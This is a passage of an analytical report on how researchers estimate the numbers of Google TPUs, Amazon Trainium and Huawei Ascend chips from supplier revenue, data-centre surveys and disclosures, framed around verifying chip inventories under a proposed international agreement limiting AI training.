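# Counting AI chips that leave no public sales record: Google, Amazon, Meta and Huawei

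## How AI chips are made, and why some leave no sales record

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's are the best known. Google has its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), as do Amazon (Trainium) and Meta (MTIA), and in China, Huawei sells the Ascend line. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025.

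Parts of that estimate are much less certain than others. Nvidia sells to many companies and reports the revenue to its shareholders every quarter. Google has mostly ordered TPUs for its own data centres, and Huawei sells Ascends inside China, and neither publishes how many chips went where. This usually matters only to financial analysts, but it would matter to governments if they wanted to agree on limits to AI development, because each would have to know how many chips the others have. Production data on silicon wafers, packaging and memory might be able to replace the missing sales records.

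### What an agreement would have to count

The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training is hard to see from outside, but chips are easier to look for because they are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. The parties would therefore locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and keep any large cluster in a monitored facility.

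A baseline inventory is the agreed count of accelerators that exist on the day the agreement begins. If the baseline is 100,000 chips too low, a party could keep those chips in an undeclared building, and no later check on new production would reveal them. Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips using supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-consumption data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors could also compare a party's declaration with a total based on production.

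Chips differ so much in speed that the inventory also has to use a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

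Raw chip counts can be very misleading without conversion to H100-equivalents. In the January 2026 data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Google received about 301,000 older TPU v5e chips in the last quarter of 2024, equivalent to only 60,000 H100s. The 173,000 newer TPU v6e chips it received that quarter were equivalent to 161,000 H100s.

Scher and colleagues define the unit with 16-bit arithmetic instead, at 989 trillion operations per second. The choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips' speeds, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Their monitoring begins above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, and chips operate well below full speed in real training, so an illegal run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be practical.

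The H100-equivalent is only a rough unit. It is based on specifications on paper, and Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software, so an H100-equivalent from one designer may not be as useful as one from another. The conversion works best for training, where arithmetic speed tends to be the bottleneck.

### From wafer to data centre

The companies that handle a TPU do not publish their production logs, so an outsider has to infer most of what each one has on record from what it must bill, test or ship.

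Google develops the chip with Broadcom, an American chip company that Epoch AI describes as Google's long-running partner on TPUs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and nearly all the world's AI chips pass through it. Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank disc of silicon enters the line. Over the following months, TSMC prints the circuits onto the wafer, partly with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC has to know whose design is on each wafer to bill the customer, but only those two companies see the bill and the matching order.

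Each wafer holds many copies of the chip's logic circuit, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Test equipment checks the dies, and TSMC discards those that don't work. The share that passes is the yield. Someone who knows the number of wafers but not the yield can work out only the maximum number of chips those wafers could have produced. The foundry has the test results, and the customer may have them too, but outsiders generally work from estimates.

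To become an accelerator, a working die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits in stacks beside the logic die and is the most expensive component of the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins the dies and memory stacks in a single package using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. After one more test, the accelerator can be counted as a single finished unit. TSMC records how many packages it finishes, and the memory makers record how many stacks they sent and who paid for them, but these business records are also private.

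The accelerator then goes onto a circuit board with its power supply and connectors to form a module. A manufacturer, often in another country, builds several modules into a server along with ordinary processors and networking parts. Server makers normally keep serial numbers, at least for warranties. Whenever the goods cross a border, the importer files a customs entry. Officials can read each line of that entry, but the public sees only totals by product code.

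The last record on the route is the data centre's own equipment register. It is probably the best record, since the operator needs to know which machine is in which rack, but it is also the one that a party hiding chips would control completely.

### Why Nvidia's chips are easier to count

Very little of this reaches the public for any company. Nvidia's chips are easier to count because it reports data-centre revenue and divides it into networking and compute, with compute making up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI takes the compute figure and subtracts a small amount for software and cloud services (about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024). It then needs only prices and the mix of chip models to estimate how many chips were sold. Nvidia has also disclosed total shipments for its two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell, which can be used to check the estimates.

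Epoch AI's estimates are less certain for chips that leave no sales record. It estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range from 580,000 to 797,000. For Google's TPU v6e in the same quarter, the range runs from 118,000 to 242,000, so the top is about twice the bottom. The entries for Amazon's Trainium2 in early 2024 have no range. Huawei's entries have one, but a note beside them says not to take it too literally because no revenue model supports it.

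Nvidia's accounts contain much less information about where the chips went. Its five largest customers made up slightly over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, but Nvidia did not give each one's share, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from analysts' reports and the customers' capital spending. Much of the hardware also passes through server makers before it reaches its final owner. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

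### In-house chips and domestic chips

It is tempting to put TPUs and Ascends together as chips without sales records, but the records are missing for different reasons.

An in-house chip is designed by or for the company that mainly uses it. The main examples are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, it has no sale of a finished chip to report. Google publishes its capital spending, about $90 billion in 2025, but not how much of it went on chips.

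There is no public, itemised count of TPUs, but they do leave other records. Google pays Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent about $12–13 billion on the chips themselves in 2025. A TPU from Taiwan must also pass through customs before it can run in an American data centre. Together, Google, Broadcom, TSMC and the customs service could probably reconstruct the number of TPUs quite well.

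A domestic chip, such as Huawei's Ascend, is designed and sold within one country. Ascend may have many buyers, and presumably each has an invoice, but those invoices stay in China. The finished chips don't cross a border, so no foreign customs service records them. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Ascend sales abroad, so it assigns all the chips to Chinese customers as one group.

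This distinction matters for an agreement because the American government could probably close the in-house gap at home by requiring companies to report, but it has no such power over Huawei's customers. China's government could count Ascends if it chose to, but other governments would have to believe the number. Finding the chips once they are in use is also difficult. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who chart the world's AI clusters with Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

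In-house chips are also becoming harder to separate from chips sold to other companies. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, reported in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer them through its cloud. Accept All's *Chips & compute*, a news digest, lists a Bloomberg story of 29 November 2026 on Amazon's preparations to sell its chips to other companies. Outside sales create invoices, which should make the total easier to estimate. They also spread the chips among more owners, so an analyst can no longer assign every TPU to Google. New in-house designs are still appearing as well. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

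### What customs codes identify

Most accelerators cross at least one border, but import statistics are a poor substitute for sales records. Customs services sort goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes that has no code for AI accelerators.

OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two customs codes as stand-ins for AI hardware: 854231, which covers processors and controllers, and 847180, which covers a residual group of data-processing machines that includes servers. A data-centre chip and a washing machine's controller can both fall under 854231. Neither code identifies the model, so even if a shipment contained only accelerators, its customs code would not show whether they were TPUs or H100s. World Trade Atlas groups similar codes under the label "AI-related" and says that this grouping is its own, not a customs category.

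World imports under trade code 854231 came to $304 billion in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for that year add up to about $32 billion of Nvidia and Google accelerators at purchase prices. Even if all of them had been shipped as bare chips under that code, which they surely weren't, about nine-tenths of the value would have been other products.

An inventory based on customs records can also vary depending on which country's records it uses. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She reads the gap as consistent with smuggling.

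Customs data are more useful for showing broadly where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an explorer, released in October 2026, that combines customs records with domestic production figures. By its estimates, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China, which have to be estimated from production data because the finished chips don't pass through customs.

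### How much of the world's computing power is at stake

If in-house and domestic chips were a rounding error, an agreement could live with poor counts of them. They are far from that. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents on the same 8-bit basis:

| Designer | Main route to users | Shipments, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
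| Nvidia | open sale | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | in-house | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | open sale | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | in-house | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | domestic | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google, Amazon and Huawei together supplied about 29% of the new computing power in that quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the total stock was over 66%, similar to its share for the quarter. Huawei's share is larger by chip count, at roughly 6% of chips shipped in 2025, because its Ascend chips are slower than the leading American designs. The figures leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI doesn't track but believes are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

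Google's output has grown quickly since then. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. That is about a tenth of the world's stock in May, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

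Small percentage errors therefore amount to a lot of hardware. The in-house and domestic chips in the table add up to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A 10% miscount of that one quarter would be about 130,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 8,000 clusters of the smallest size that the draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor.

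## Google's TPUs: a count built from a supplier's revenue

Broadcom turns Google's architecture for each TPU into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom's reported quarterly revenue therefore includes Google's spending on TPUs, and Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI takes Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, subtracts networking equipment and what other customers paid for custom chips, and divides the remainder by the average price of a TPU. Only the AI chip revenue comes directly from Broadcom's accounts. Epoch AI estimates the other figures from remarks on earnings calls, analysts' reports and a model of what each TPU costs to make.

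### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. That includes networking products as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its executives have said that XPUs make up roughly 65–70% of the total, which gives XPU revenue of $8–8.5 billion for 2024.

Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main XPU customers in 2024. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, and Epoch AI subtracts this from Broadcom's XPU revenue to estimate that Google spent $7–7.5 billion. The method works well for 2024 because Meta published its spending.

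In 2025, Broadcom's AI revenue rose to about $20 billion, including about $13 billion from XPUs. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of the 2025 total in three ways, rather than by subtracting a disclosed payment. Google's total capital spending grew by roughly 75% between 2024 and 2025, and if TPU spending grew at the same rate, TPU spending reached $12–13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of XPU revenue imply roughly $12 billion. Other analysts' models give $11–13 billion.

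These figures agree closely, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Capital spending also covers buildings and other hardware, so TPU spending could have grown faster or slower than the total, and the 90% share is itself an estimate. The $13 billion figure also can't be right if XPU revenue was $13 billion, because that would leave nothing for Meta, which had paid almost $1 billion the year before. The true figure was probably $12 billion or a little less.

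Even the list of customers is uncertain. In September 2025, Counterpoint Research wrote that Broadcom's three existing XPU customers were believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If ByteDance bought many chips in 2024, Google spent less than the subtraction suggests.

### What Google pays for a TPU

Google's contract with Broadcom is private, so Epoch AI estimates the price from a bill of materials, a list of the parts in one accelerator with their quantities and costs. It calculates the cost of the logic die from the price of a TSMC wafer, the size of the die and the yield, and the cost of the HBM from the amount of memory and reported memory prices. It then adds the costs of advanced packaging, the circuit board, power hardware, assembly and testing.

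The result is what a TPU costs Broadcom. To get what Google pays, Epoch AI needs Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's central assumption is a 60% margin, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Its plausible range is 50–65%, which would put the chip's price between $2,000 and about $2,860. For a fixed amount of spending, a 50% margin implies over 40% more chips than a 65% margin.

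The evidence for Broadcom's margin comes mostly from remarks to investors. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, which was then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom said margins on these chips were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said margins in the AI business would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other chips, which suggests 60–65%. All of this describes Broadcom's custom chips as a group, and Google, by far the largest customer, may well have negotiated a better deal than the others.

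The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each generation. The last column divides $12 billion by the median price.

| TPU | Google's preview | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price | Chips for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | early 2020 | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 | 5.2 million |
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 3.5 million |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 4.4 million |
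| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 2.0 million |
| v6e | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 2.9 million |
| v7 | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 1.0 million |

These prices leave out the cables and switches that connect TPUs to each other. Broadcom counts those as networking, which Epoch AI has already subtracted from the revenue, so the revenue and the prices it is divided by cover the same hardware.

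An outside research firm's prices for the older chips are very close to Epoch AI's, at $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e. But the firm put the v7 at only $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst $13,000. This difference matters because the v7 has been the main TPU of 2026, and the same spending would buy 50% more of them at $8,000 than at $12,000.

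### How the product mix changes the count

Suppose Google spent $12 billion on TPUs in a year. That would buy either about 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each or 1 million v7 chips at $12,000 each. Broadcom's revenue would be the same in both cases, so the estimated count depends on the mix of chips the analyst assumes.

The difference is much smaller in H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures, a v6e is worth about 0.93 of an H100 and a v7 about 2.3. The 2.9 million v6e chips therefore come to 2.7 million H100-equivalents and the 1 million v7 chips to 2.3 million, so Google gets a similar amount of computing power per dollar from both. It got far less from the v5e, which is worth about 0.2 of an H100. The same $12 billion would buy 4.4 million v5e chips, equivalent to fewer than 900,000 H100s.

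Counts of chips and counts of H100-equivalents are sensitive to different mistakes. An inspector who expects a certain number of chips in a building needs to know how many are v6e and how many are v7. An agreement that sets limits in H100-equivalents depends more on when Google switched from buying v5e chips to v6e.

Epoch AI estimates the mix of TPU versions from industry reports and conversations with experts. TPU production tends to switch quickly from one chip to the next, whereas Nvidia's old and new generations overlap for several quarters. Google has roughly two parallel lines of TPUs, with cheaper chips aimed at inference (running a finished model), such as the v5e and v6e, and larger chips for training, such as the v5p and v7. Google's announcements help date the start of each chip's production, which usually comes before or around the public preview, but they don't include how many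 of each chip Google bought.

The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, as a revision in January 2026 showed. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed faster switches to new chips, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominant by early 2025. It also lowered the top of its range for Broadcom's recent margins from 70% to 65%. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by only about 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%. Google has never published a total, so nobody outside the supply chain can check whether the new estimate is more accurate.

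The model also largely omits the oldest chips, because its data begin in late 2022. The missing chips would add little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom supplied about 21,000 v4i chips in the last quarter of that year, which together equal only 1,440 H100s. A physical inventory would still have to include any older TPUs Google has kept.

### The estimate for early 2026

Epoch AI shows the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the revenue, mix, costs and margin at random from their plausible ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results form the interval.

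For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI began with Broadcom's own forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for the financial quarter ending in early May. Broadcom expected networking to make up about 40%, which left $6.42 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assumed that 85% of this was for TPUs, or about $5.46 billion. Converted to the calendar quarter, which includes a month from Broadcom's previous financial quarter, the result was:

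| TPU | Estimated chips, Q1 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| v7 | 310,000 | 232,000–399,000 |
| v6e | 131,000 | 29,000–229,000 |
| Total | 441,000 | 261,000–628,000 |

The top of the interval for the total is 2.4 times the bottom. The v6e count is much less certain than the v7 count, with a top almost eight times its bottom, because it's unclear how quickly Google was moving away from the v6e. The v6e matters less in computing power, because v7 chips account for about 85% of the roughly 835,000 H100-equivalents in the median estimate.

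The interval for the total may be too wide in one respect. Its ends are the sums of the ends for the two chips, as if both counts would always be too high or too low together. An error in revenue or margin would move both counts in the same direction, but an error in the mix would move them in opposite directions, since money spent on v7 chips couldn't also have been spent on v6e chips.

But a simulation accounts only for the uncertainties built into it. HSBC, for example, forecast that Google would make up 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Using 78% instead of 85% would lower the estimate by about 8%, or 36,000 chips.

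Other forecasts can differ much more. You estimates roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than Broadcom shipped in the second quarter, which puts the second quarter at about 485,000. Adding the first-quarter estimate gives about 1.7 million TPUs in nine months. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gave a projection of 4.3 million for the whole year. For both to be right, Google's suppliers would have to ship about 2.6 million TPUs in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. The projection looks far too high, unless Epoch AI's revenue method misses many chips.

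These figures are for chips that Broadcom has delivered. Some of those chips will be in a warehouse or an unfinished data centre, so even a perfect estimate of deliveries wouldn't match the number of TPUs in operation on the day an agreement began.

### What happens when Google adds suppliers

The method assumes that Broadcom supplies all of Google's TPUs, which is ceasing to be true. In 2026, Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Broadcom supplies the 8i, but the 8t comes from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan told investors in September that the company was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's chip, although work on MediaTek's had started earlier.

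Once the 8t ships in volume, a count based on Broadcom's revenue will leave out the new TPUs designed for training, which matter most for an agreement on training runs. An analyst could repeat the calculation for MediaTek, but would need its revenue from Google, its margin and the cost of the 8t, each of which adds error.

Marvell, another American chip designer, may also become a supplier. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports an August agreement to design custom chips for Google's TPU systems, along with a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion. That sum is the value of about 59 million shares at $206.58 each, not spending on TPUs, and it doesn't show how many chips Marvell will make or whether they will be accelerators.

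Broadcom's other customers are growing, so more revenue has to be subtracted to estimate what it earns from TPUs. Constellation Research reports that custom chips made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to early August. That total included OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno. Broadcom expected production shipments of Meta's MTIA in the following quarter, for which it forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue. If the custom share stays at 73%, custom chips would bring in about $15.8 billion, and an error of ten percentage points in TPUs' share of that would shift the estimate by $1.6 billion, or about 130,000 v7 chips. In 2024, custom chips brought in $8–8.5 billion over the whole year, so the same error would have shifted the full-year estimate by about half that dollar amount.

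### Chips for Anthropic, Meta and other customers

Google used to be the only direct buyer of TPUs, and the AI company Anthropic was the first large exception. In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed an order of about $10 billion from an unnamed customer. Counterpoint Research thought the customer was OpenAI. In December, Tan said it was Anthropic and that the order was for Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An analyst who accepted Counterpoint's view would have treated the order as another company's chips and wrongly subtracted about $10 billion from the TPU count, nearly as much as Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025.

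Chips also cost more when they are sold in finished racks. The Next Web describes the first phase of Anthropic's deal as 400,000 Ironwood chips (Google's name for the v7) in finished racks worth about $10 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI estimates that Google pays $12,000 for a v7 alone. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than twice the reported number.

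Using a single higher price for Anthropic wouldn't fix this for long. TMTPost's *博通 AVGO* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's orders were moving from complete machines to the core chips. Broadcom's revenue per TPU would then fall again, and an analyst who kept using the higher price would count too few TPUs. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices for outside buyers, but it will need to know what each contract includes.

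SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that Anthropic has committed to over one million TPUs, with around 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud service. Google owns the rented chips, but Anthropic uses them. An inventory has to list chips either by owner or by user, or it will count those 600,000 twice.

Google now also sells TPUs itself. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that deliveries to customers' own data centres began in the second quarter of 2026, according to the chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company. She expected the vast majority of the revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta, one of the customers, is already using some of the chips there. Oracle's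 TPU service is due to start in 2027, according to Parekh. The terms of OpenAI's purchase aren't public.

For now, these sales are a small part of the total. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google was still keeping most TPUs for itself.

### Whether outside sales create new records

Google's TPU sales do leave records, but the public ones are mostly in dollars or gigawatts. Alphabet said in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to growth in its cloud business, but Parekh notes that it gave no figure. A figure would be of limited help because a TPU system also contains storage, networking and software, as Google Cloud's chief executive explained in Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. An analyst would still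 have to estimate how much of the price was for chips.

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, is more detailed. Parekh reports that it lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and another $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud. It does not give the TPU share of the Google Cloud commitments. Both figures are promises to pay over several years, so they can't show how many chips Anthropic has on a particular day.

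Power capacity may turn out to be more useful than revenue for counting TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Its earlier deal was for up to one million TPUs and a little over one gigawatt, or about one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would be roughly 3.5 million chips, though newer TPUs may well use more power each.

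A Morgan Stanley forecast fits this conversion quite well. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that the bank expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At one kilowatt per chip, that is $26,000 per TPU, close to the $25,000 in Anthropic's first order. The two prices may not be independent, because analysts read each other's work, but an analyst who knows both the cost and the power of a deal can estimate the number of chips in two ways.

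Adding the new records to the old ones would count some chips twice. When Google buys a TPU from Broadcom and sells it to Meta, the same chip appears first in Broadcom's revenue and later in Alphabet's. A TPU that Anthropic leases through Broadcom may appear in Broadcom's revenue and again in Anthropic's lease commitments. Avoiding this would require delivery lists with serial numbers, which none of these companies publishes.

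When Google sells TPUs to another company, the buyer also knows the number, which gives an inventory a second source that it lacks for TPUs Google uses itself. A government with access to both companies' figures could compare how many TPUs Google has delivered to Meta with how many Meta has received.

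## Amazon's Trainium: an estimate tested against a disclosed count

An analyst can't count Amazon's Trainium chips the way Epoch AI counts TPUs, because Amazon has no supplier like Broadcom whose revenue tracks chip volume. Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2, the model launched in late 2024, costs Amazon about $4,000, but Amazon doesn't publish its total spending on the chips, so an analyst can't divide that total by the unit cost to get a count.

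In early January 2026, Epoch AI instead used Amazon's data centres to estimate that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, which made the estimate about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals roughly 730,000 H100s, more than three times the computing power Amazon added in the last quarter of 2025.

### From two campuses to 2.5 million chips

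Epoch AI began with Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It tracks two Rainier campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, and scales up from them to all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

The table gives the inputs for the end of 2025, from the version of the model that Epoch AI now publishes.

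| Input | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | – | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | – | 60–90% |

The campus counts come from satellite images and Amazon's statements. The images can show how many buildings are finished, but not how many racks are inside or which chips they hold. SemiAnalysis, which also models data centres from satellite images, notes that the Rainier buildings follow the same blueprint as Amazon's ordinary cloud data centres from five years earlier. Amazon has confirmed that New Carlisle uses Trainium2, and Epoch AI thinks Madison probably does too.

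Amazon's statements are also ambiguous. When Amazon launched Rainier on 29 October 2025, it reported nearly 500,000 chips and a target of one million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's range for New Carlisle runs between those two numbers. The market research firm TrendForce likewise read the target as applying to the Rainier system. But Business Chief's *How is CEO Andy Jassy Leading Amazon’s AI Investments?* describes the target as the number of chips Anthropic had signed up to use, which could include chips elsewhere. If that is right, the target is poor evidence for the number of chips at New Carlisle.

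Epoch AI's data-centre estimates usually have an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For Madison, Epoch AI widened this interval to cover 90%.

Epoch AI estimated Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips from SemiAnalysis's figures for Anthropic's total Trainium capacity. In the first quarter of 2025, mostly before the two campuses opened, that capacity was roughly 15% of its fourth-quarter level. If Anthropic kept using the older capacity, Rainier could make up at most about 85% of the total by the end of the year.

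Epoch AI calls its estimate of Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 a "rough guess". Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% between the second and third quarters of 2025, as Rainier was coming online. Three-fifths of the third quarter's revenue was therefore new, so a large part of that quarter's revenue probably came from Rainier. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of it than Amazon's own services did. Both facts suggest that Anthropic used most of the chips, but neither helps much in choosing between a share of 60% and one of 90%.

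### How the shares multiply

By the central estimates, the two campuses held about 1.03 million chips. If both shares are at the top of their ranges, the campuses account for 85% × 90%, or 76.5%, of all Trainium2 chips, and the total is about 1.35 million. If both are at the bottom, the campuses account for 70% × 60%, or 42%, and the total is about 2.46 million. Even if Epoch AI had known the exact number of chips on both campuses, its estimate of the total could have been off by hundreds of thousands.

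Uncertainty in the campus counts widens the range further. Setting every input to its most extreme value would give a range of 0.9–3.7 million chips, but a simulation rarely draws all the extremes at once. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3–2.7 million.

Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is within that range, near the bottom. This is only weak evidence that the range was well chosen, because Epoch AI published this version of the model after Amazon's announcement. The January estimate of 2.5 million used the same kinds of evidence but was much higher. The 1.03 million chips on the campuses would be only 41% of that total, slightly less than the lowest combination of shares in the table.

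### What Amazon disclosed

Amazon (2026) wrote in its fourth-quarter results, published on 5 February, that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On that day's investor call, Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the number was "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The true number was therefore probably between 1.4 and 1.5 million, since Amazon would presumably have said 1.5 million if it could.

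"Landed" could mean that the chips had been delivered or that they were running. Epoch AI tries to count deliveries for every company so that the totals are comparable. But "fully subscribed" means that customers had taken all the capacity, which suggests the chips were running. If so, Amazon had received more than 1.4 million.

The date creates an error in the other direction, because the number seems to describe 5 February rather than the end of the quarter on 31 December. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. At that pace, roughly 125,000 more would have arrived in the five weeks between the two dates. Epoch AI kept its estimate of 1.4 million for the end of 2025, give or take perhaps 10%. It made the correction on 23 March.

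No outsider audited the count. It appears in a list of highlights, separate from the financial tables, and Amazon marked even the tables as unaudited. A listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, so Amazon probably didn't invent the number. But it had a reason to choose a flattering definition, because it wanted investors to see that its chips were popular. A party declaring its chips under an international agreement would often have an incentive to undercount them, so the accuracy of a number given to investors is weak evidence that a declaration to inspectors would be complete.

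### Where the estimate went wrong

If Epoch AI correctly counted the chips at the campuses, those campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's January estimate assumed far too many chips elsewhere. But there are reasons to think the campus counts were also too high.

Epoch AI's corrected timeline estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and another 450,000 in the first half of 2025, for a total of 750,000. Its data-centre model estimates that the two campuses alone held about 750,000 chips in mid-2025. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon had almost no Trainium2 chips anywhere else.

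The February highlights also describe Rainier as a cluster of "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, about half of Epoch AI's count for the two campuses. Amazon may have repeated its October figure or meant only New Carlisle. If the number was current and covered both campuses, they held roughly 36% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's campus count would then have been about twice the real one, and the main mistake would have been in that first step rather than in the shares. Amazon's total can't settle this because it doesn't include a breakdown by site, which an inspector would also need to find the chips.

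### The forecast from packaging allocations

Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year earlier. In February 2025, it forecast that TSMC would produce about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on how much advanced packaging capacity TSMC had allocated to them.

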